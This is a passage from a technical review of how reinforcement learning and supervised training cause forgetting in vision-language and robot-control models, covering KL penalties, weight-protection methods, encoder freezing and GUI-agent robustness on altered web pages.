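The comparison with SFT has a similar weakness, because the SFT models trained on answers alone while the RL models wrote out their reasoning. SFT cut the score on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard college-level questions, from 51.2 to 24.8, but much of that drop could be because the model stopped reasoning before it answered.

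### A penalty on the wrong inputs

Luo's group has a good explanation of why the KL penalty protects so little. During training on a new task, GRPO's penalty is an average over that task's inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Forgetting is a change in behaviour on earlier inputs, so the quantity to control is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{earlier}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

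The two expressions also take the divergence in opposite directions, but the difference in inputs matters more.

Suppose the accounting policy initially clicks the Save button correctly 90 per cent of the time in either font, and is then trained further only on sans-serif screens. Afterwards it still succeeds 90 per cent of the time in sans-serif but only 40 per cent of the time in serif. If each click counts as either a hit or a miss, the KL penalty on the training screens is zero, whatever its coefficient. The divergence on the serif screens is 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.55, but the training objective does not include it.

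In practice the two quantities are related, because the model processes both fonts with the same weights. This is presumably why divergence on digits predicted forgetting on clothes in Shenfeld's toy experiment. The relationship is an empirical regularity, though, and the font example shows how it can fail.

A guarantee requires the second quantity. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy before the new training, $\pi$ the policy after it, and $\eta$ the average reward on the earlier task. Then

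$$|\eta(\tilde\pi)-\eta(\pi)|\;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{H\,\bar D}{2}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest difference in reward between two answers to the same input, which is 1 for right-or-wrong rewards. $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. $\bar D$ is the mean KL divergence per token from $\tilde\pi$ to $\pi$, measured along answers that the old policy generates for earlier inputs.

The proof has three steps. The expected reward can't change by more than $B$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions. That divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, which equals $H\bar D$.

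For one-choice answers the bound can be quite tight. In the font example, $H = 1$ and $\bar D ≈ 0.55$, so the loss can be at most about 0.52, and the actual loss is 0.50. (Nothing in the proof requires the "earlier task" to be one the model trained on, so serif screens qualify.)

The longer the answers, the smaller the divergence per token must be for the bound to guarantee a small loss. For $B = 1$ and $H = 100$, a mean divergence of 0.0002 per token guarantees a loss of at most √(100 × 0.0002 / 2) = 0.10, while a divergence of 0.01 allows a loss of up to about 0.71. At 2,048 tokens, the maximum in Luo's training, the bound gives no guarantee if the divergence is above roughly 0.001, because it then allows the model to lose everything.

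A small divergence on earlier inputs rules out serious forgetting, but a large one does not show that the model has forgotten anything. A model that rephrases its answers may diverge a great deal and stay just as accurate.

### Protecting weights when the old data is gone

Trainers often no longer have the earlier data, and for pretraining they could hardly replay it all. Luo's group therefore proposes Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), which restrains certain weights instead of the model's answers. For small changes, the divergence on the earlier task is approximately

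$$\bar D\approx\tfrac12\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2$$

where $\tilde\theta_k$ is the value of weight $k$ before the new training and $F_k$, its Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old policy's output probabilities are to it. (The full formula also has terms for pairs of weights, which this version drops.) A weight with a large $F_k$ should therefore stay put.

Computing $F_k$ would need the old data and extra gradient calculations. CPO substitutes something the trainer already has, the distance each weight moved while the model learned the earlier task. After every task, it takes the weights that moved most in each weight matrix or other parameter tensor, the top 2.5 per cent in the two larger models and 10 per cent in the smallest, and adds them to a protected set $S$. Later training minimises

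$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|$$

with $\lambda = 100$ and GSPO's loss as the RL term.

On the five tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model finished at 67.3 per cent with CPO, against 55.9 with GSPO alone, and had learned each task about equally well. The drop with CPO was 2.4 points. CPO also beat the best competing method at the other two model sizes, by 3.9 and 10.9 points.

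Both the choice of protected weights and the absolute value in the penalty affect the result. Protecting a random set of the same size gave a final score of 56.2, barely better than GSPO. When the group squared the distances instead of taking their absolute values, many protected weights each moved a little, and the score fell to 57.4.

The theory behind the choice is less well supported than these results. It assumes plain gradient descent, in which weights with larger gradients tend to move further. The experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and so removes much of this difference in movement. How far a weight moves may still indicate its usefulness, but for some other reason.

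The outside benchmarks show how CPO affects pretrained vision. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 64.3 on them after CPO, up from 59.5 before training, and scored 75.9 on DocVQA. Luo's group suggests that skills from one task help with others as long as later training does not erase them. None of the five tasks involves reading documents, so the DocVQA gain is also a further sign that the original score of 65.0 understated the model's reading ability.

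The RealWorldQA score did not recover with CPO. It was 49.4, nearly 19 points below the original model's score and 10 below that of GSPO, the method CPO extends. Results varied by model size. The smallest model slightly exceeded its original score, while the largest ended 5.1 points below its own.

Such a gap is unsurprising given CPO's design. CPO protects no weights during the first task, and afterwards it protects only those that moved a lot during RL. It never identifies the weights that matter for what the model learned in pretraining, so it protects any that fall outside this set no more than GSPO does.

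### Robot models that hardly forget

The strongest evidence against Luo's pessimism comes from robotics. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026; not the Hu group that surveyed graphical interface agents) trained vision-language-action models on a sequence of simulated manipulation tasks, using GRPO and LoRA with no special protection against forgetting. They measured forgetting as the average drop in success rate on earlier tasks. For OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points on three sets of tasks, where the negative figure means that success on earlier tasks improved. Success on held-out tasks rose by 3 to 6 points. Forgetting also stayed below 2 points when each task had its own camera position or lighting.

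On-policy training alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. Hu and colleagues removed one component at a time on the spatial arrangement tasks. All numbers below are percentages or percentage points.

| Setup | Final success | Forgetting | Change on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, large model, LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| SFT instead of GRPO | 29.9 | 78.7 | −50.4 |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | −51.5 |
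| Small model (12 million parameters) | 13.1 | 11.4 | −56.2 |

The small model's forgetting looks mild only because its success rate had already fallen 53.7 points from its starting level, leaving little more to lose.

The group attributes the benefit of size to geometry. In a space with billions of dimensions, two arbitrary directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so an update for one task barely affects another. This means the dot product of the two gradients in the erosion argument is near zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated the overlap between the new task's gradient and the weights that matter for pretraining at 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

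LoRA's benefit does not seem to come from low rank. At rank 512, its weight changes had an average effective rank of 303, close to the 325 of full training, yet forgetting was 0.6 points, compared with 40.9 under full training. Hu's group suggests the cause is how unevenly full training spread its changes across layers. A simpler difference is the size of the changes, which were about ten times larger under full training, measured by the nuclear norm. LoRA usually tolerates much higher learning rates than full training, so if the full-training run used a rate chosen for LoRA, that rate may have caused part of the forgetting.

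Luo's runs trained every weight instead of using LoRA, which could explain why their models forgot so much more. But Lai and colleagues also trained every weight and lost only 2.3 points over seven tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation. Luo's learning rate was five times theirs, which matters a lot if damage grows with the square of the rate. However, the RL runs in *RL's Razor* used even higher rates, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and their models forgot little after training on a single text task.

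The distance between tasks is perhaps the better explanation. The robot tasks share a camera view, a robot arm and an action format. Luo's model went from medical images to grid routes to geometry, and most of its tasks required a different kind of answer. Luo's group also deliberately chose tasks that were unfamiliar to the model. Chen's simulation predicts more forgetting in that situation, and Lou and colleagues found something similar when new categories replaced old ones. Training on Luo's five tasks with LoRA would be a fairly easy way to distinguish between the two explanations.

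### A case where removing the penalty caused collapse

If the usual KL penalty constrains the model only on the current task's inputs, it should help most when the old skills and the new reward concern the same inputs. Video PreTraining (Baker et al., 2022) is one such case. Its model learned to play Minecraft by imitating online videos, then trained by RL in the same game with a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) recounts that without the penalty the model made early progress but then collapsed, which Baker's group attributed to catastrophic forgetting.

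In a long game, some necessary skills earn a reward only after the agent has mastered the earlier steps. Until then, RL doesn't reinforce those skills, and the agent can lose them before they become useful. A penalty that keeps the agent close to its pretrained behaviour preserves them in the meantime. The text experiments in which the penalty proved unnecessary had no such delay, because their models received a reward after every answer.

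Poyarkov and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on OpenVLA in a simulated manipulation task. They froze the base model and trained a LoRA adapter with PPO, adding a penalty for diverging from a version of the policy trained on demonstrations. They kept the penalty at full strength for the first 100,000 steps, then reduced it to zero by step 300,000. Its benefit evidently lasted long after that, since the policy succeeded in 93 per cent of familiar scenes after a million steps, while plain PPO needed two million steps to reach 92 per cent.

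The reference policy had already learned the robot task, so the experiment is more a test of whether a KL penalty can speed up learning than of whether it preserves pretrained vision. Both finished policies succeeded 76 per cent of the time on scenes with changed visuals.

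## Where the loss occurs, and whether freezing the encoder prevents it

Unlike a KL penalty, freezing the encoder keeps its weights unchanged. This can prevent a loss of visual ability only if the loss would have occurred in the encoder. Most of the evidence comes from robot models trained by imitation learning, which is SFT on recorded demonstrations. It shows what narrow training can do to an encoder, but it is less informative about RL.

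### Lost depth information in a robot's encoder

The clearest report of encoder damage comes from imitation learning. In *ReVLA*, Dey, Zaech and colleagues (2024) tested three robot models in visually unfamiliar scenes and found that they lacked robustness. One of them, OpenVLA, has two vision encoders. SigLIP learned from captioned images and DINOv2 from images alone. DINOv2's features contain a good deal of geometric information, such as the distance to each surface. In the summary *ReVLA@ICRA*, co-author Jan-Nico Zaech attributes OpenVLA's failure at estimating depth to forgetting in DINOv2.

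*MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that depth maps made from the pretrained DINOv2 features show rich geometry, while those made from the fine-tuned features are almost uniform. Depth maps are more informative than a general similarity score because they test for a specific kind of information. But they show a loss only if researchers retrain the depth estimator on the fine-tuned features. An estimator fitted to the pretrained features could also fail if fine-tuning changed how the features encode depth without removing that information.

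Dey's group repaired the encoder by merging models, which in its simplest form means averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

*ReVLA* gradually moved the encoder from its fine-tuned weights ($\alpha = 0$) back towards its original pretrained weights ($\alpha = 1$) while continuing to train the language model. The gradual change presumably matters because the language model had learned to use the altered features and needed time to adjust. In visually changed scenes, *ReVLA* improved on OpenVLA by 77 per cent at grasping objects and 66 per cent at lifting them.

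Undoing the changes to the encoder restored some of the robot's robustness, which is better evidence that those changes had reduced it than the depth maps are. The language model was also trained further, so the encoder may not account for the whole gain.

### Failures with a stable encoder

Imitation learning can also make a robot fail in changed scenes while barely changing its encoder. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained the robot model π0 on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. For each of four ten-task sets, they taught the model one task at a time, mixing in 1,000 stored frames from every earlier task.

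π0 forgot almost nothing in the original scenes. The group then changed the scenes in seven ways, including the camera position, lighting, background, object layout and wording of the instruction. Success in the changed scenes was lower right after the model learned a task, and it kept falling as the model learned others. This further drop averaged 40, 48 and 42 percentage points in three of the sets and 16 in the hardest.

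To locate the change, the group used CKA to compare the model's features just after it learned each task with its features at the end of training. In the original scenes, the features drifted little in any part of the model. They drifted more in the changed scenes, but the extra drift was at most 0.02 in the vision encoder, slightly larger in the combined image and language features, and largest in the module that produces actions. The encoder was freer to change than the rest of the model, because the group trained all of the encoder's weights but used LoRA on the language model and most of the action module.

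The two groups measured different things, so this result may not contradict the findings on OpenVLA. Ruiz and colleagues averaged the features of all the patches from each camera into one vector before computing CKA. That score could stay high if an encoder lost spatial detail but kept its overall description of the scene, and flat depth maps are a loss of this kind. The action module's score is also uncertain, because the group measured it at the first step of a process that turns random noise into movements, when the features contain a lot of noise. All the results come from one model and one random seed.

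The group also fitted probes to the later layers to predict the three-dimensional position of the object that the robot was handling. Probes fitted in the original scenes did very badly in the changed ones, with a median $R^2$ of −1.32 for the combined features and −3.33 for the action features. An $R^2$ below zero is worse than always guessing the average position. New probes fitted in the changed scenes did better in most cases, so much of the information was apparently still there, but in a form that the original probes could not decode.

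In the two easier sets, the tasks the model could still do after a change of lighting tended to be the ones it could still do after a change of camera or background, with average correlations of 0.73 and 0.82. If the encoder had lost a specific ability, such as coping with new viewpoints, one would expect camera changes to produce a different pattern of failures from the other changes.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, also studied the same model under imitation learning, but they locate the forgetting more in the vision-language backbone than in the action head. They made π0 forget by storing only 10 frames per task, then swapped parts between copies saved before and after it learned the next task. Performance on the old task fell more with the newer backbone and older action head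 than with the older backbone and newer head.

The backbone contains both the encoder and the language model, so swapping it cannot show which of them the loss occurred in. A harmless rearrangement of features also appears as a loss, because the older action head was never trained on the newer backbone's features. Retraining suggests that much of the measured loss was such rearrangement. Starting from the newer backbone, π0 regained its best performance on the old task in 6 to 11 per cent of the original number of steps, whereas a small model trained from scratch needed 33 to 187 per cent.

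### Changes inside the language model

Which features drift most depends on the robot model. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren et al., 2026) compared versions of two models saved before robot training, after general robot training and after fine-tuning on LIBERO. Features at the text tokens changed most in π0.5, while in OpenVLA those at the image tokens changed more than those at the text tokens. The OpenVLA result fits the DINOv2 result, but *VLA-Trace* averaged CKA over the layers that process image and text together, so the cause could be the encoder or the language model.

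π0.5 and OpenVLA also pass visual information to their actions by different routes. When Shi's group blocked the action tokens from attending to the image, π0.5's success rate fell from 93.5–99.5 per cent to at most 4 per cent, while OpenVLA still succeeded up to 44 per cent of the time. Blocking OpenVLA's action tokens from attending to the prompt reduced its success rate to zero on every set of tasks. In OpenVLA the prompt comes after the image, so the prompt tokens can collect visual information and pass it to the action tokens. If training disrupted that step, the robot would act as if its vision were poor, even with a perfect encoder.

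Something similar happens in ordinary multimodal models, without robots or RL. In *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise bird species and everyday objects from the image tokens at each layer of the language model. The probes were clearly less accurate in the middle layers than where the tokens entered the model. Over the same layers, the representations of patches from different objects also became more alike. During supervised training, the model's answers to questions about images improved while the probes' accuracy declined. The group found the same drop in the middle layers when the encoder was frozen.

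The RL experiments in FrozenLake gave the opposite result, since a probe could count the holes in a map more accurately from the middle layers of the language model than from the encoder's output. Both results can be true, because a language model may make the answer to one question easier to extract while degrading details that its text output rarely depends on. So a drop in one probe's accuracy doesn't show that the features have become worse in general.

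### A POPE score near zero

Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, report the largest loss. After imitation learning on robot data alone, Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE, the yes-or-no test of whether an object is in the image, fell from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent. They interpret this as a complete collapse of general visual understanding.

The score is too low for that explanation. POPE has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so a model that could not see at all would still get about half of them right by guessing. To get almost every question wrong, a model has to stop giving answers that the scoring program recognises. (Some evaluations report POPE as an F1 score, which is zero for a model that always answers "no". A near-zero F1 would not require blindness either.)

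The training loss depends only on the predicted movements, so nothing encourages the model to keep its final features in a form it can turn into words. Training could easily make the model unable to produce "yes" or "no" even though its visual features still hold the answer.

Another of the group's results is harder to explain this way. Scores still fell steeply when they trained a model on an equal mix of robot data and general questions about images. That model was still being trained to answer in words, so it may have lost more than the answer format.

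### Freezing the encoder during RL

Few RL studies compare a frozen encoder with a trainable one in otherwise identical runs. In the geometry experiments, grounding after 100 steps was about the same with both, although those runs differed in other respects. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-thinking Reasoning* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) made a better-controlled comparison on two models with 38 billion parameters, much larger than most in this field. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MathVision and OlympiadBench are hard tests of mathematics and science.

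| Model | MMMU | MathVista | MathVision | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B, original | 61.22 | 69.50 | 31.32 | 23.06 | 46.28 |
| After RL, encoder frozen | 66.33 | 74.70 | 47.96 | 49.22 | 59.55 |
| After RL, encoder trainable | 65.44 | 72.40 | 48.68 | 49.53 | 59.01 |
| InternVL3.0-38B, original | 69.33 | 72.20 | 32.93 | 25.50 | 49.99 |
| After RL, encoder frozen | 69.00 | 75.20 | 49.08 | 49.95 | 60.81 |
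| After RL, encoder trainable | 67.67 | 71.60 | 49.34 | 50.51 | 59.78 |

Freezing the encoder raised the average by 0.5 points in one model and 1.0 in the other. The whole advantage came from MMMU and MathVista, which cover a broader range of questions. On the two harder tests, the trainable encoder did slightly better. InternVL3.0 with a trainable encoder also ended below the original model on MMMU and MathVista, as expected if the erosion argument is right. But the gaps are small, and each setting was run only once. On MMMU, the difference between the two versions of InternVL3.0 is about 12 of 900 questions.

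The training was also an unusual kind of RL. The multimodal model first described each image in words. A separate text-only model then reasoned from the description to an answer. Shen's group kept the shortest correct piece of reasoning for a question, provided that the description had led to correct answers often enough. Kept examples received a reward $R$ of 1 and all others 0, and the model $\pi_\theta$ learned from the approximate gradient

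$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)\big]$$

where $y$ is the reasoning, $x$ the question and $v$ the image. Examples with $R = 0$ contribute nothing, so this is nearly the same as SFT on the kept examples. There was no KL penalty, and the reasoning came from another model, so the run lacked the protection that on-policy samples seem to give. Under GRPO, the choice between freezing and training the encoder might matter less.

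### Why robot studies disagree about freezing

Two studies tested freezing in imitation learning on the same four tasks of SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot set-ups. Huang and colleagues found that freezing the vision encoders generally helps, while *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it does serious harm. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Group | Model | Everything trained | Vision frozen |
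|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | MiniVLA-OFT | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.00 | 23.95 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.75 | 25.50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PaliGemma-1 | 55.25 | 13.25 |

With frozen vision, all four models scored between 13 and 26 per cent. The disagreement comes almost entirely from the scores with full training. Full training worked badly for MiniVLA-OFT, which has a language model of only half a billion parameters, so freezing looked like an improvement. Zhang's group searched for a suitable learning rate first, and their fully trained models scored much higher. The comparison is rough because the models and the number of test attempts also differ, but it suggests that freezing mainly helps when full training works badly.

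Freezing was more useful to MiniVLA-OFT in unfamiliar scenes, where general features would be expected to matter most, but freezing one encoder helped more than freezing both. When Huang's group froze both encoders, average success with new surroundings and objects rose from 8.9 to 15.0 per cent. It rose to 33.6 per cent when they froze only DINOv2, and to 29.7 per cent when they froze only SigLIP. This model apparently needed to keep some of its pretrained visual features and adapt others. Freezing the language model instead reduced success to about 1 per cent.

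Zhang's group found no such benefit on CALVIN, which tests a robot in a scene that was not in its training data. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model completed an average of 3.86 out of five consecutive tasks when fully trained and 2.86 with a frozen encoder. PaliGemma-1 dropped from 3.51 to 0.50.

The encoder might only have to adjust to the difference in appearance between simulated images and photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-4B. Before the usual policy training, they trained the model to predict a robot's movements, written as tokens, from real camera images. At this stage, they trained only the language model in one version and the encoder as well in another. The table gives success rates on SimplerEnv in per cent.

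| Extra training on real images | Encoder then frozen | Encoder then trainable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 56.3 |
| Language model only | 28.0 | 56.3 |
| Language model and encoder | 45.7 | 59.4 |

When the encoder stays frozen during policy training, adapting it beforehand adds 18 points, while adapting only the language model adds almost nothing. The extra images were real, so computer-generated images can't be the whole problem. Zhang's group concludes that controlling a robot requires visual features that pretraining on images and text does not supply. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause, because robot arms over tabletops are also rare in web images, and the encoder may have needed to adapt to such scenes.

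Features learned from captions might be too imprecise for controlling a robot. The caption "a spoon on a towel" is still true if the spoon moves two centimetres to the left, but a gripper aimed at its old position would miss. Freezing the encoder preserves everything it learned from captions but prevents it from gaining the missing precision. Further training can add that precision, but a narrow set of demonstrations doesn't train the encoder to keep the rest of what it learned.

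Whether freezing the encoder is worthwhile probably depends on how much the new images differ from the pretraining data. Shen's models worked on diagrams and exam questions, which resemble their pretraining data, and freezing barely reduced their performance. The robot tasks involved less familiar images and a new kind of output, and freezing reduced performance by up to 42 points. The breadth of the training data also matters. Song and colleagues improved several encoders by training them on millions of varied examples. In Wang and colleagues' supervised runs with Qwen2.5-7B and a CLIP encoder, making the encoder trainable raised the OCRBench score from 332 to 369 out of 1,000, while performance on general questions about photographs changed little.

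### Between frozen and fully trainable

Several methods let the encoder adapt while limiting how far it moves. Huang and colleagues' method, Module-Wise Proximity Scheduling (MAPS), allows some parts of the model to move further than others. An ordinary update first takes the weights of part $k$ to $\tilde\theta_t$. The method then pulls them back towards their pretrained values $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_t=\tilde\theta_t-\lambda_k\,r_t\,(\tilde\theta_t-\theta_0),\qquad r_t=\frac{\max(0,\;\gamma_t-\gamma_{t-1})}{\gamma_t}$$

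Here $\gamma_{t-1}$ and $\gamma_t$ are the distances from the pretrained weights before and after the update. If an update increases the distance from 10 to 12, then $r_t = 2/12$. With $\lambda_k = 1$, the pull brings the weights back to a distance of 10. With $\lambda_k = 0.5$ they end at 11, and with $\lambda_k = 0$ they stay at 12. The pull applies only when a small move towards the old weights would also reduce the current loss.

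The strength $\lambda_k$ is greatest for DINOv2 and falls in equal steps through SigLIP and the connecting layers to zero for the language model. In MiniVLA-OFT, this raised success on familiar SimplerEnv tasks from 13.5 to 30.0 per cent and on unfamiliar ones from 8.9 to 35.8 per cent. On a real robot arm, with ten attempts per task, success rose from 40.0 to 72.5 per cent on familiar tasks and from 22.5 to 52.5 per cent on altered ones.

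The schedule accounts for only part of the improvement, because simply freezing DINOv2 did almost as well in the simulator, with 30.5 and 33.6 per cent. The benefit also nearly disappeared in MiniVLA-VQ, a related model for which full training already worked. Its success rate went from 44.0 to 42.5 per cent on familiar tasks and from 32.9 to 34.4 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

LoRA is a simpler compromise. In the robot RL runs of Hu, Shim and colleagues, it led to far less forgetting than training every weight. But it does not guarantee robustness, since Ruiz and colleagues used it on the language model and the action module, and those were the parts whose features drifted most in changed scenes.

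Another option is to keep a frozen copy of the whole model beside the trained one. In TwinBrainVLA, two copies of the same vision-language model process the image, and at every layer the trained copy can attend to the frozen copy's features as well as its own. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the pair succeeded on 64.5 per cent of SimplerEnv attempts, compared with 55.2 per cent for a single trained model. When Yu's group made both copies trainable, success fell to 58.8 per cent, so most of the gain depends on freezing rather than on size alone. Running the second model requires extra computation. Since the frozen copy includes a language model as well as an encoder, the result doesn't show which of the two needed to be preserved.

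### Losses that freezing cannot prevent

Freezing the encoder and projector keeps the visual tokens for a given image the same, but the language model that processes them can still change. This is how the models that Ye and colleagues trained on gray canvases lost some of their grounding. Freezing also preserves the encoder's existing weaknesses, so if its features didn't distinguish two similar icons before RL, they won't afterward.

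Protecting the layers that read the encoder requires a constraint on those layers. Wang and colleagues' method, predictive regularisation, adds a term to the usual text loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\!\big(f(h_i^{\,l}),\,h_i^{\,0}\big)$$

Here $h_i^0$ is the feature vector of patch $i$ as it enters the language model, and $h_i^l$ is the vector for the same patch at a middle layer. A small network $f$ predicts $h_i^0$ from $h_i^l$, and the loss falls as the prediction gets closer. The middle layer can still transform the image, but it has to keep enough detail for the prediction. No gradient flows into $h_i^0$, so training can't lower the loss by simplifying the target.

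The target comes from the current encoder, not the pretrained one, so the term would not stop a trainable encoder from drifting. Huang and colleagues' approach for robots instead compares the model's features with those of a frozen teacher, so it can penalise drift from the original.

Wang's group tested predictive regularisation on nine benchmarks, using supervised training and a frozen CLIP encoder. With Vicuna-7B as the language model, it improved all nine scores, including MMStar, which rose from 30.3 to 34.6. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, it improved six scores and lowered three, with MMStar falling from 43.5 to 42.6.

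## Whether failures on changed layouts, styles and fonts come from reinforcement learning

A policy that misses a restyled button may have been just as brittle before RL. To find out how much brittleness RL added, one has to compare two drops in accuracy $A$, that of the trained model and that of the model it started from:

$$\text{added brittleness}=\big(A^{\text{RL}}_{\text{original}}-A^{\text{RL}}_{\text{changed}}\big)-\big(A^{\text{start}}_{\text{original}}-A^{\text{start}}_{\text{changed}}\big)$$

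Suppose the RL-trained accounting policy clicks correctly on 98 per cent of the old screens and 80 per cent of the altered ones, while the model before RL scored 85 and 70 per cent. Accuracy drops by 18 points with RL and 15 without it, so RL increased brittleness by 3 points, even though it also raised accuracy on the altered screens from 70 to 80 per cent. Most studies of changed screens don't report all four of these figures, or they compare models that differ in more than RL.

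### Three related models on altered web pages

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang group behind predictive regularisation) comes closest to such a comparison for screens. The researchers took 390 steps from saved copies of real websites, each step with one target element, and rendered every page in four versions: unchanged, restyled, zoomed out to 70 per cent, and with smaller text. Restyling applies a random design theme and shuffles the order of buttons. The small-text version cuts font sizes by a fifth but never below 11 pixels, so 12-pixel text shrinks by only 8 per cent. Because the researchers worked with the pages' code, they could locate each target automatically after a change. Reviewers then discarded any step where one of the versions was wrong or ambiguous.

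Each page has a direct instruction, such as "click the 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "click the button above 'Email'". A click counts as a hit if it falls inside the target's box.

Wang's group tested three models with 7 billion parameters. The first is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model for the other two. ByteDance made UI-TARS-1.5 by training the base model further on about 50 billion tokens of interface data, which the group describes as SFT followed by DPO. GTA1 starts from UI-TARS-1.5 and adds GRPO with a reward for clicking the target. The table gives accuracy on the unchanged pages in per cent, then the drop in percentage points after each change. A negative drop is an improvement. All figures are averages over runs with and without written reasoning.

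| Pages | Instruction | Qwen2.5-VL (base) | UI-TARS-1.5 (SFT, DPO) | GTA1 (then GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Direct | 86.9 | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| Unchanged | Relational | 45.0 | 35.0 | 65.8 |
| 70% zoom | Direct | 3.3 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 70% zoom | Relational | 4.9 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Restyled | Direct | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Restyled | Relational | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Smaller text | Direct | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
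| Smaller text | Relational | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Only the zoom lowered accuracy for all three models on both kinds of instruction. Because the base model was also affected, some of this brittleness existed before any of the extra interface training. The base model's drop on direct instructions could be chance (p = 0.07), but its drop on relational instructions is less likely to be (p = 0.02). GTA1 was the most accurate model on every version of the pages. On zoomed pages it followed 57.8 per cent of relational instructions correctly, more than the base model did without the zoom.

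Wang and colleagues conclude that the models remember absolute positions at a fixed scale. As evidence, they describe models clicking on whatever element now occupied the target's old position. If the accounting program's page shrank towards its upper left corner, the centre of the Save button would move from pixel (960, 656) to about (672, 459), and a policy that had memorised the old position would miss.

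But zooming out also shrinks the button from 128 by 32 pixels to about 90 by 22, less than half its former area. A policy whose clicks are usually off by a few pixels would miss more often even if it had memorised nothing, and the label would be harder to read. The accuracy figures can't separate these causes, but it would help to count how many misses landed on the old position and how many landed just outside the new box.

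### Many changed answers, little net loss

A change can alter many individual answers while leaving average accuracy almost the same. To measure this, the group paired each result on an unchanged page with the result on its altered version. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that went from hit to miss, $c$ the number that went from miss to hit, and $n$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{b+c}{n},\qquad \text{net change}=\frac{b-c}{n}$$

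McNemar's test asks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain. Pairs with the same outcome on both pages don't favour either direction, so the test ignores them. With the usual correction for whole-number counts, its statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 correspond to p < 0.05. (For fewer than 25 flips, the group used an exact binomial test instead.)

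Three models, two kinds of instruction and two reasoning settings make 12 combinations. With 390 pages for each combination, there are 4,680 pairs per change. For the zoom, $b = 485$ and $c = 241$. The flip rate is 726 / 4,680 = 15.5 per cent, the net loss is 244 / 4,680 = 5.2 points, and $\chi^2$ = 243² / 726 ≈ 81.3.

| Change | Worse | Better | Flip rate | Net loss | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
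| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points | 81.3 |
| Restyled | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points | 4.7 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points | 2.2 |

Restyling changed nearly as many outcomes as the zoom did, but new successes offset most of the new failures. A new theme can make one button blend into its background and another stand out, and shuffling can move a target towards or away from where the model tends to click. Other outcomes probably changed because the model's choice was nearly a tie, and almost any change to the pixels would have altered it. Outcomes changed about twice as often with relational instructions, on which the models were already much less reliable. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would miss most of the 378 new failures, which still matter to people who use the software.

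Wang and colleagues call the net change from restyling indistinguishable from zero. This is the safer reading, although the pooled result has a p-value of about 0.03 under McNemar's test, which seems to contradict it. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each page contributes 12 pairs with the same target, from three related models, so a theme that hides one button can cause several flips at once. If each pair is scored +1 for worse, −1 for better and 0 for no change, and $\rho$ is the average correlation among the 12 scores from one page, the variance of the net change is $1+11\rho$ times what the test assumes.

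The restyling result is no longer significant once that factor exceeds 4.65 / 3.84 ≈ 1.21, which requires a correlation of only 0.02. The zoom result would stay significant even if a page's 12 scores always agreed, since 81.3 / 12 ≈ 6.8, still above 3.84. These calculations ignore any similarity between pages from the same website. Testing each combination separately avoids the problem because each page then counts only once. Nine of the 12 tests were significant for the zoom, one for restyling and none for smaller text. With 12 tests at the 5 per cent level, one false positive would not be surprising.

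### How much of the drop came with GRPO

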